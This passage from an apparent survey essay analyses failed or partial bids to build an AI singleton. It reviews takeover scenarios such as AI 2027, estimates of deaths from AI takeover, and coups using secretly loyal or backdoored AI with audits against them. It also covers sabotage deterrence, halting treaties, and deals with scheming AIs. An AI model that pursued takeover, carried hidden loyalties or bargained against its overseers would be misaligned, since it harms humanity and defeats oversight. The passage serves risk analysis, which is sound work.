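| Superintelligence can't overcome nuclear deterrence, or rivals block the decisive weapons | Partial control or contested bid |
| A small group uses the AI to seize power, or leaders refuse to use it | Flawed singleton or plain failure |

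Barnett and Scher think many of these failures would be catastrophic, but they don't estimate how likely each one is. Only a lost lead, a technical dead end or a refusal to use the AI would normally leave the world much as it was.

None of the seven is a collapse after victory, but Amadori, Behrens and colleagues consider that possibility in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026). They describe a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to neutralise everyone else's defences easily. But they point out that the winning state, especially a democracy, might not remain stable. Whoever controlled the AI could override the government and the army, and an engineer or a hacker might gain that control through a hidden backdoor, so the world could have a new ruler overnight even if no rival state had recovered.

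### Five futures with two endings each

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used a more systematic method. Working for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, they consulted experts, identified the main uncertainties and combined different assumptions about them into five scenarios. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the best systems.

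In the "Arms Race" scenario, the United States starts a secret AI project in 2026, and China steals models from the leading American company the following year. An American cyberattack later cuts much of the power to China's main AI site. By mid-2028, China's president fears that the United States will soon have an unbeatable military lead. He proposes that both countries pause military AI, and links the offer to Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. Washington refuses because it can't check whether China is complying.

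In one ending, China invades Taiwan, automated systems on both sides retaliate within seconds, and each country strikes the other's data centres. The story stops after the United States warns that it will treat another attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. In the other ending, China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, and the United States agrees to pause some military AI programmes if China does the same. Outside auditors move into major data centres. Governments restrict commercial AI so tightly that markets fall further, and the world splits into three blocs that expect each other to cheat.

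The war is a contested bid that turns violent through a preventive attack, as in the commitment problem described earlier. The standoff is closer to a plain failure, since nobody wins and several powers survive, but it leaves people worse off than before the race. The illustrative arithmetic near the start gave plain failure the same value as not trying, and the standoff is one reason to think that value is too high.

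In another scenario, three American companies gain something like partial control without any fighting. By mid-2027 they have about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. By threatening to withdraw their services, they get the European Union to weaken a data law, and they then use the same threat against American states. Elections continue, but governments avoid any policy that might provoke the companies.

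In "Loss of Control", the worst of the ten endings, AI systems that had seemed loyal seize power in 2032, but their goals conflict. They avoid a war by building a joint successor, Descendent, which pursues a weighted compromise between their aims. A few of the original systems had cared about humanity, so Descendent sets aside safe zones with a combined area the size of North America. The people there are healthy and comfortable but are not allowed to leave. Birth rates collapse, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain, while Descendent has settled hundreds of star systems.

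### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Rival AIs also build a joint successor in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that draws on trends in AI and about 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, an American company finds signs that its best AI is working against it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind.

If the company keeps racing, its AI gains the trust of the government and the army. The American and Chinese AIs then agree on a successor that appears to keep the peace. In 2030, this successor kills humanity with biological weapons. If the company slows down, it returns to AI whose reasoning people can read, then builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. That AI makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. The Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup, and a world government forms, largely under American control.

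Both endings therefore produce a singleton, and they differ because of one decision by a small committee. The slowdown looks like a successful bid, though people who doubt that a few officials and executives would choose well for everyone might call it a flawed singleton. *AI 2027* has no ending in which the bid fails halfway, so it helps little in judging how bad that would be. No one knows whether hostile AIs could settle their differences by designing a successor.

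### Exercises with human players

*AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game about what advanced AI might mean for animals, in which the players helped decide the ending under rules set by the organisers. In the game, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China expanded its own production and made a deal with the European Union for components. A pause agreement soon collapsed. China began stockpiling food, and by the final turn a third world war looked likely. One participant said that both runs of the game had ended in escalation between the two countries, with animal welfare pushed aside.

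Two runs are very little evidence, because even if half of all such games stayed peaceful, two in a row would escalate a quarter of the time. Players also don't have to live through the war they start, so they may take risks that real leaders would refuse.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis that might also be a step towards a world transformed by AI. A companion report of the same title (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The players had to recommend a response for the US government, so the exercises are more useful for finding gaps in official plans than for learning how a bid to build a singleton would end.

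### How many people an AI takeover might kill

The most explicit estimate of deaths is in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50% of the people now alive would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

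In Greenblatt's estimate, the largest cause of death is industrial growth. AIs with no interest in people might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use, so even a slight wish to spare humanity might be enough. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a wish, either because they cared a little about people or because others, such as aliens they might one day meet, would reward them for sparing people.

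He then allows for AIs that are impatient, caught in an industrial race with each other, or prone to neglect very small goals. Given these possibilities, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and a 5% chance from the takeover itself if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction first. If these extinction risks are independent, they combine to 22.5%, close to his rounded figure of 25%.

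In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. The whole sum is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or roughly half of humanity.

Greenblatt includes failed attempts in this sum as part of the deaths from the takeover itself, which he puts at about 25% of people when industrial growth doesn't cause extinction. For example, one AI might release a pandemic and lose before another AI takes over. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would gain from mass killing. He also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, for the reasons given earlier about contested bids.

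He doesn't give a separate number for failed attempts. His estimate assumes that AIs do take over eventually, so it leaves out every attempt after which people stay in control. For example, a contested bid that killed a billion people and ended in the bidder's permanent defeat would add nothing to his 50%.

The result depends heavily on the estimated 85% chance that the AIs would care even a little about people. One reader who replied to the notes put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. He argued that training good enough to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Replacing 85% with 15% would raise the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity from about 25% to nearly 90%.

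### A rival estimate with little in the middle

In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, John-Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt, arguing that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If people saw the oceans starting to boil, they would fight back, and the AI would have to wipe them out or lose. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

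He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly work out how few resources it would need to keep people alive. He argues that today's models usually defy people when they slip into a deluded or malicious persona, and that a more powerful AI might do the same.

| Outcome | Chance overall | Share of takeovers, if only the upper two rows count as takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or a few people kept as if in a zoo | 29% | 78% |
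| A superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% | 22% |
| A superintelligence kills fewer than 1% | 63% | – |

Levin's 8% for the middle outcome isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's much larger figure, because it is a share of all futures, including those without a takeover. If AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. This fits his other numbers if takeovers are the 37% of futures in the upper two rows and the middle outcome kills about half of humanity. The middle outcome would then make up about 22% of takeovers, and 78% plus half of 22% is 89%.

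The bottom row could include some terrible near misses. One per cent of humanity is now about 80 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War killed. A contested bid that killed 50 million would therefore count as having relatively few deaths, although that is five times Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe. Also, unlike an air crash, a war can end when the losing side surrenders. Levin's argument is therefore more convincing for a superintelligence that has escaped all control than for a state or a weaker AI that overreaches.

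Levin and Greenblatt would classify the same future differently in their estimates. Levin would probably group Descendent's safe zones with extinction, because he puts zoo-like survival in that category. Greenblatt would say humanity had survived, and he would not count a fall in the birth rate as deaths.

### Surveys and base rates

Larger surveys cover broader outcomes. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That question groups extinction with outcomes in which people live comfortably under a machine nobody can remove.

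A 2022 forecasting tournament did separate extinction from lesser catastrophes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, report that the median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, but only a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. People with excellent forecasting records gave about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups seem to have thought that some people would probably survive an AI catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with Levin's view. But the forecasts predate today's AI systems, and the difference between two medians isn't a proper estimate of the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction.

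Estimates by prominent individuals vary so much that an average would mean little. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list from Wikipedia that runs from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to more than 95% for Yudkowsky. Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a Californian AI safety bill, raised his estimate from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% includes deliberate misuse, so these people aren't all answering the same question.

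The nearest thing to an estimate of partial control comes from Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He looked at events that resemble the arrival of AGI and estimated what share of resources the newcomer ended up with. His weighted averages were 6% when a much more intelligent species appeared, 20% for governments and corporations, and 31% from a crude projection of how much of the economy AI might automate. Combining the evidence in different ways, he concluded that AGI might control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources. He put the probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

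Freitas-Groff describes this as a rough exercise with many subjective choices. It also can't distinguish partial control from a chance of total control. An expected share of 20% could mean that AGI is certain to control a fifth of the world, or that it has a 1 in 5 chance of controlling everything and otherwise controls nothing. And if the AGI serves people well, its control might not be bad.

### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

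A person or a small group could also use AI to take over the world. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking this would be worse than a takeover by AI. He presents his argument as a rough research note and gives no numerical estimates.

Davidson first compares the values that AIs and humans could be expected to have. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still sometimes profit from them. AI developers mostly try to reward kindness and honesty, and they can watch an AI far more closely than a society can watch its members. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than a random person. But only some AIs and some people would seize power, so a takeover wouldn't come from an average AI or a random person.

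This selection could reverse the comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose AIs' values score 60 on average, where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 30 because nobody knows much about what future AIs will want. Humans' values score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve and only those below 30 seize power, the AIs that do so average about 14 and the humans about 23. The AIs' average falls further because their scores vary more.

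Davidson thinks this exaggerates the problem for AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on what they want for the world than on how much they respect rules and other people's rights. Developers might give an AI good aims but fail to make it accept human control, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. A human who seized the world would more probably be a narcissist or a psychopath. Nobody knows how much selection would really lower each group's average score, but if it lowered the AIs' by only 30% as much as in the example and the humans' by 70% as much, the AIs would average about 46 and the humans about 31, putting the AIs ahead again.

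He thinks two further points favour AI. Humans are more likely to torment people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange aims would have no reason to do. He also expects any AI capable of taking over to be too intelligent to make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from a rival. He considers this very important, though he admits that a human ruler could do just as well by following an AI's advice.

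Davidson raises some of the best objections himself. AI companies may increasingly train their systems on tasks that a program scores automatically, which rewards completing the task rather than kindness. An AI with drives shaped by this training might use the future for something people would find almost worthless. A human ruler might behave better after winning, since he would have no rivals to fear and more wealth than he could use.

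The experiments on emergent misalignment also count against Davidson's argument, because they suggest that an AI's good behaviour before a takeover may be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Human rulers also have less reason than an AI to make the Earth uninhabitable, since they need air, food and water and would usually want company. Davidson does note that some people may not mind human extinction in itself.

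Davidson's argument is also less reassuring about near misses than about AI takeovers in general. He expects that an AI that seized power would have goals humans could recognise and would broadly approve of. If so, a universe of paperclips is unlikely, but Tomasik's worst cases come from AIs with nearly human values. Davidson's low estimate of the danger of sadism assumes that nothing reverses or badly distorts those values.

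### Comparisons that nobody has estimated

There seem to be no published estimates of how likely a bid is to end in each of the four kinds of near miss, how many people a contested bid would kill if the bidder lost for good, or how much worse partial control would be than the multipolar world it replaced. Even the broader question of how AGI would affect US-China competition has received comparatively little rigorous attention, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American defence think tank CNAS.

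Greenblatt and Levin both think their disagreement should make little difference to what anyone does. That is reasonable if the choice is between preventing a takeover and allowing one, but some choices make one kind of disaster less likely and another more likely. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point but raises the chance of a long war that people eventually win by 5 points. On Greenblatt's figure of 50% deaths from a takeover, the first effect saves 0.5% of humanity on average. The second kills more people than that on average if such a war would kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

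## How the chance of a near miss could be reduced

The world could avoid a near miss in three ways: nobody tries to build a singleton, an attempt fails before it does much damage, or countries unify power by consent and with enough care that the result is good and lasts. Making an attempt less likely to succeed isn't enough, because a measure that slightly weakens whoever is making the attempt may turn a quick victory into a long war. Most of the main proposals could therefore prevent one kind of near miss and cause another.

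### Keeping a small group from seizing power with AI

An attempt to build a singleton might begin as a coup in one country. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that whoever seized power in the country with the best AI might go on to control the rest of the world, perhaps indefinitely. They focus on AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

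Every ruler so far has needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can stall or leak. AI workers would remove this check if developers made them loyal to one person, which the report calls singular loyalty. This could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots may then carry out an illegal order.

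An AI could also be secretly loyal to somebody. An executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AIs could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually some of them would be running the army's drones. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But Davidson and his co-authors concede that planting a secret loyalty in a leading model without anyone noticing would be very difficult with the AI of 2025.

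A small group with exclusive access to the best AI systems could be dangerous even if no army used AI. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build such systems, and once AI can do the research, hardly anyone inside those companies will need access. The report estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of AI workers. It could have them design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign.

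In one of the report's stories, a scientist named Reeves runs a national AI project. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots and promises a "more rational governance structure". He seems to believe he is preventing a disaster, but if he went on to rule the world, the result might be a flawed singleton.

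The report describes four ways to get an armed force for a coup without needing soldiers, and proposes rules against each.

| How the plotters get an armed force | Main rule against it |
|---|---|
| Military AI obeys a single leader | No individual may command enough of it to stage a coup |
| Military AI is secretly loyal to an outsider | The army uses several independent AI projects, and AI refuses to help plant loyalties |
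| Plotters hack the army's AI | Defenders first use the best hacking AI to find and fix weaknesses |
| AI designs and builds a private army in secret | Several government bodies oversee AI weapons research and any factory that could switch to making weapons |

Developers would also have to enforce these rules. Forethought wants independent auditors to search each model for hidden aims, with access to its internal workings, training data and preferably training code. Different teams would control different stages of development. The developer would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that later tampering could be detected. Another team would try to plant a loyalty in a model or get hold of an unrestricted one, under conditions as realistic as possible.

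Audits could still fail, because a company may have much better AI than its auditors, and any AI that helps with the audit might be secretly loyal. Some misuse also looks innocent in a single conversation, since lobbying is legal and finding a security flaw in software is the first step towards fixing it. The report therefore recommends that staff review records of use over many sessions.

Using several AI suppliers would make a clean takeover much less likely, but it could make a contested bid more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI project has an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. An army that buys everything from one project has a 5% chance of being wholly compromised. If it buys equally from three, the chance that all three are compromised falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is rises to about 14%. Plotters who controlled a third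 of the robots might give up, or they might fight the rest. It would help to fit autonomous weapons, as the report suggests, with remote off-switches that people control and that don't depend on the AI's own judgement.

A determined leader might remove these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also think many plotters are opportunists who would never start without an easy opening. This seems plausible, because the officers in ordinary coups also tend to act only when they expect to win. But the claim that such measures could reduce the risk to "very low levels" is a judgement, and nobody has tested the measures against an AI of the kind the report describes.

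### Threatening to sabotage a bid

Rival states could also try to make a bid fail early. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would disable its project. They might begin with spying and quiet tampering, move on to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try.

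They think this standoff already exists to some extent. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection so that harmless projects don't look threatening.

If the threat of sabotage works, it prevents both a flawed singleton and a war. If it fails, the sabotage gives the bidder a reason to hit back, which leads to a contested bid. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state threatening sabotage would have to attack first, over research whose importance might be unclear.

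*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) focuses on this second difficulty. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better training method, so spies could miss a real bid or report one that doesn't exist. If they checked a rival every month and had a 1% chance each time of mistaking ordinary research for a bid, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be about 45%.

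Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, because destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere or what the engineers have learned. A six-month delay would let a rival overtake a leader that was three months ahead, but not one that was two years ahead. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest against the bidder with the largest lead.

### Halting the race under inspection

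An agreed halt would aim to prevent any attempt. In 2025, Barnett, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Members, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those that used between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so the ban would cover models far weaker than today's best.

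Inspectors would enforce this by tracking the specialised chips that AI needs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored building. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need around five years to do 10^24 calculations. A group that hid a cluster of that size would therefore progress slowly, unless it also found a more efficient way to train. If efficiency doubled every year, a run of the same size in five years would achieve what takes 32 times as much computing now. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods.

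A halt would prevent every near miss that depends on superintelligence if everybody obeyed it, but a country that secretly broke it could gain a lead that nobody else was ready to counter. A Baruch Plan that was only partly observed might have had the same effect. The draft agreement allows members to act against a country that endangers it, by force as a last resort, so enforcement could itself start a war. A halt could also collapse after ten years, and countries might then race with better factories, more chips and less time to react than they have now.

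In November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Unlike the draft treaty, an American ban without a Chinese one might only change who was in the lead.

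### Building advanced AI together

Countries that don't want to stop could develop the technology jointly, which is the closest of these proposals to unifying power by consent. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) suggests modelling such a project on the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964, and many more joined later. Members voted in proportion to their investment, which gave the United States about 61% of the votes at first. But important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States couldn't make them alone.

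This arrangement let the leading country keep most of the control while giving others a reason to join. A similar AI project might remove a rival's reason to attack, because the rival would own part of the result. The project could also slow down for safety tests without worrying about a competitor. But satellites never gave the United States the power to ignore the other members. A country with most of the project's computers on its soil could take them over, whatever the voting rules. Members could make this harder by spreading the computers among several countries, or by requiring keys from several governments to run the most powerful systems.

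Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups gives strong reasons to be careful with any single project, national or international. If the project had no equally capable competitor, nobody outside it could reliably check its AI for secret loyalties. The project would also have less commercial reason to share its best systems, and one hidden flaw could affect every government and army that used them. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If governments do centralise, it recommends that legislatures, courts and preferably allied countries oversee the project, and that several organisations sell access to what the project builds.

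A joint project could therefore avoid a likely contested bid, though it might produce a flawed singleton instead. But if the project included America's allies and left out China, the Chinese government might see it as a larger bid, and the result could be partial control or a preventive attack.

### Making it more attractive not to try

The threshold formula for a contested bid implies that a potential bidder will demand better odds before it acts if it has more to lose. Governments could therefore offer potential bidders something they would lose by making a bid. For example, a state that is ahead could guarantee a state that is behind a share of the wealth that advanced AI produces, to avoid being attacked. The offer might appeal to both if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that each would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one in five chance of getting all of them.

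Several researchers would extend such deals to AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that they could gain more from trade than from conflict. *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers an AI whose goals differ from its makers' but which is too weak to be sure of winning a conflict with them. Its makers could promise it resources later if it admits now that its goals differ and works honestly. The makers would then learn about the danger while it was still manageable.

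But the AI has to believe the promise. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20% chance of taking over, values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and expects only 5 if it behaves, because its makers will soon replace it. Trying to take over is worth 20 to it. Its makers offer it a reward worth 30 for behaving. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will keep their word, behaving is worth 17.5, so it still does better by trying to take over. For behaving to be worth at least as much, it has to think the chance is at least 60%.

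It may be hard to convince an AI that a deal is real and will be honoured. Developers often test AIs with invented situations, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test, and today it has no court to turn to if they break the promise. Deals also risk rewarding the wrong behaviour. A company or state might build up the means for a bid in order to be paid for not making one, then take the payment and try anyway. Because the payment would have made it stronger, the later bid could do more damage. It would be safer to pay in things that are hard to turn into weapons, or to hold the reward in trust until the danger has passed.

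### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have adopted only small parts of these proposals. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

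Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an independent outside evaluator, and to put a committee of independent board members in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. The signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

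The outside evaluators and board committees resemble some of the safeguards against coups. But the four commitments don't limit how powerful a model may be, or stop a chief executive or a president from having sole access to the best one. An evaluator who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" might also miss a model's secret loyalty if the person who designed the controls had planted it. The accord could help catch accidents like the Hugging Face attack, but it does much less to stop deliberate attempts to build a singleton.

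The administration then set up two new bodies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, among others. A month later the Justice Department launched its own task force to target foreign states, international crime groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The report on coups presents insiders with legitimate authority, such as heads of state and executives, as a greater concern, and neither body has an obvious duty to watch them.

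The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on superintelligence and to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had set no date for the channel to open and had left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose.

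In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the US and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to do so. This is already a practical problem, since Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also interviewed for the article, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

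Even so, a working channel could prevent some contested bids. Without one, a government whose power grid failed because of an escaped American AI agent might conclude that it was under attack. The channel would help less against a real bid, because the bidder could use it to lie.

Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control at all times. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without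 a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

If both armies followed this rule, automated systems would be less likely to turn a false alarm into a war. But VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and neither side has said how it could check that the other was complying. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person could then approve every strike without judging for themselves whether it should go ahead.

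None of these arrangements requires either country to slow down, admit inspectors or give up a lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and Trump said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Another meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Like these arrangements, OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year were voluntary, though they had shown that a developer can stop when it wants to.

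### Sharing access or limiting spread

Some safeguards against one danger make another worse. Limiting a dangerous AI to one person makes a coup much easier, while letting everybody use it includes terrorists and hostile states. Forethought warns that keeping it from everyone works only if nobody can get round the restrictions, since otherwise the first person to do so would be the only one able to use it.

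Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a coup is 10% divided by the number of independent groups with access to the system, and that each group has a 1% chance of letting it leak. With one group, the risk of a coup is 10% and the risk of a leak is 1%. With three groups the risks are about 3.3% and 3%, and with ten they are 1% and 9.6%. The total is lowest with three groups. The best number would be higher if a leak would do far less harm than a coup, and lower if a leak could let someone make a pandemic virus.

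The report therefore recommends a different policy for each AI ability. Most people should have access to AI that is good at strategy. AI that can do AI research should be open to a developer's employees and auditors, so that they can detect secret loyalties. Military AI should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee its development. AI that is good at hacking should go first to the people who protect important systems. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase access for defensive work. This gave defenders a head start, but let one private company choose who received the protection.

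### Acting early or waiting for proof

States that want to stop a bid also have to decide when to act. An early intervention can be mild, but it may hit a harmless project. If they wait, they will have better evidence, but the bidder will also have better defences, and stopping the bid may take missiles instead of a computer virus.

Suppose one in five suspicious projects is a real bid. If each early act of sabotage has a 1% chance of starting a war, sabotaging all five projects creates about a 5% risk of war for every real bid stopped. Suppose waiting two years would let spies identify bids correctly four times out of five, but each attack would then have a 10% chance of starting a war. Stopping one real bid would take 1.25 attacks on average, for a risk of about 12.5%. On these figures, acting early is safer, despite four false alarms for every real bid. But if each early act of sabotage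 had a 3% chance of starting a war, the total risk would be about 14%, and waiting would be slightly safer.

The figures are invented, and they leave out bids that succeed while other states wait, but they show why inspection is valuable. Inspectors who could identify a real bid in its first year would let other states use mild measures against one project and leave the other four alone. The United States and China would have to open their most secret laboratories for this to work, and neither has agreed to.

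## How the damage of a near miss could be limited

If an attempt to build a singleton goes wrong, the harm will depend partly on how people prepared. Protection against slightly wrong aims has to be part of the singleton's design, because nobody can add it once the singleton is in control. Preparing for a contested bid or a collapse mostly means planning how to end the fighting and keep people alive, which governments have some experience of doing.

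### Keeping small errors away from the worst outcomes

Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering calls for more research on the principle of separation from hyperexistential risk. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page that Yudkowsky edited, defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The principle is to keep an AI's design far from any design that could lead to such an outcome. An AI that maximises a full description of human values, *V*, violates this principle because one small error could make it maximise −*V*, as in SignFlip.

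A small error could make a calculator give −34 instead of 34 for 17 + 17, and engineers simply try to prevent it. Arbital accepts that trying to prevent errors may also be the best anyone can do about extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. But most simple goals would lead to extinction rather than something worse. Far fewer goals would lead to a worse fate, so designers may be able to stay a long way from them.

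A decoy in the AI's values could limit the damage of a flipped sign, but only if the AI kept the decoy when it built its next version. The makers would add a term *W*, so that the AI maximises *V* + *W*, under which a slip of paper with a certain long number on it is the worst thing that could exist. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with slips of paper. But an AI that works properly would notice that the paper matters only because of *W*, and would leave *W* out of its next version. The AI might keep *W* if the decoy were an event that sometimes happens by itself, but *W* would then need just enough weight to make the AI put a little effort into preventing that event.

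Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, quotes another suggestion, from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which is to give one excellent world a score of 1, a different excellent world a score of −1, and everything else 0. An AI with the correct scoring would aim for the first world, and an AI with the scoring reversed would aim for the second. However, the makers would have to describe both worlds without mistakes, and they may not be able to do that for even one.

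Arbital favours limiting early advanced AIs to narrow tasks and never giving them a full description of human values. Such an AI would avoid all large side effects except those its operators had approved, so it wouldn't need a list of terrible outcomes to avoid. If it learned from examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. The GPT-2 accident of 2019 shows why this might help. If labellers had rated sexually explicit text no lower than clumsy writing, the reversed training would have favoured explicit text less.

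One reader of the page objected that an AI that can't tell death from something worse won't choose the lesser evil when it has to, and wouldn't help a patient who was begging to die. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since valuing something means preferring it to something else. Keeping that knowledge from today's language models would be even harder, because they learn from human writing, which describes almost every horror anyone has thought of. An AI can know about a horror without having a goal that refers to it, but the knowledge may easily lead to such a goal. The principle also rules out asking an early AI to work out what is best for everyone, which is how some people hope a good singleton would be built.

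### Failing in a milder way

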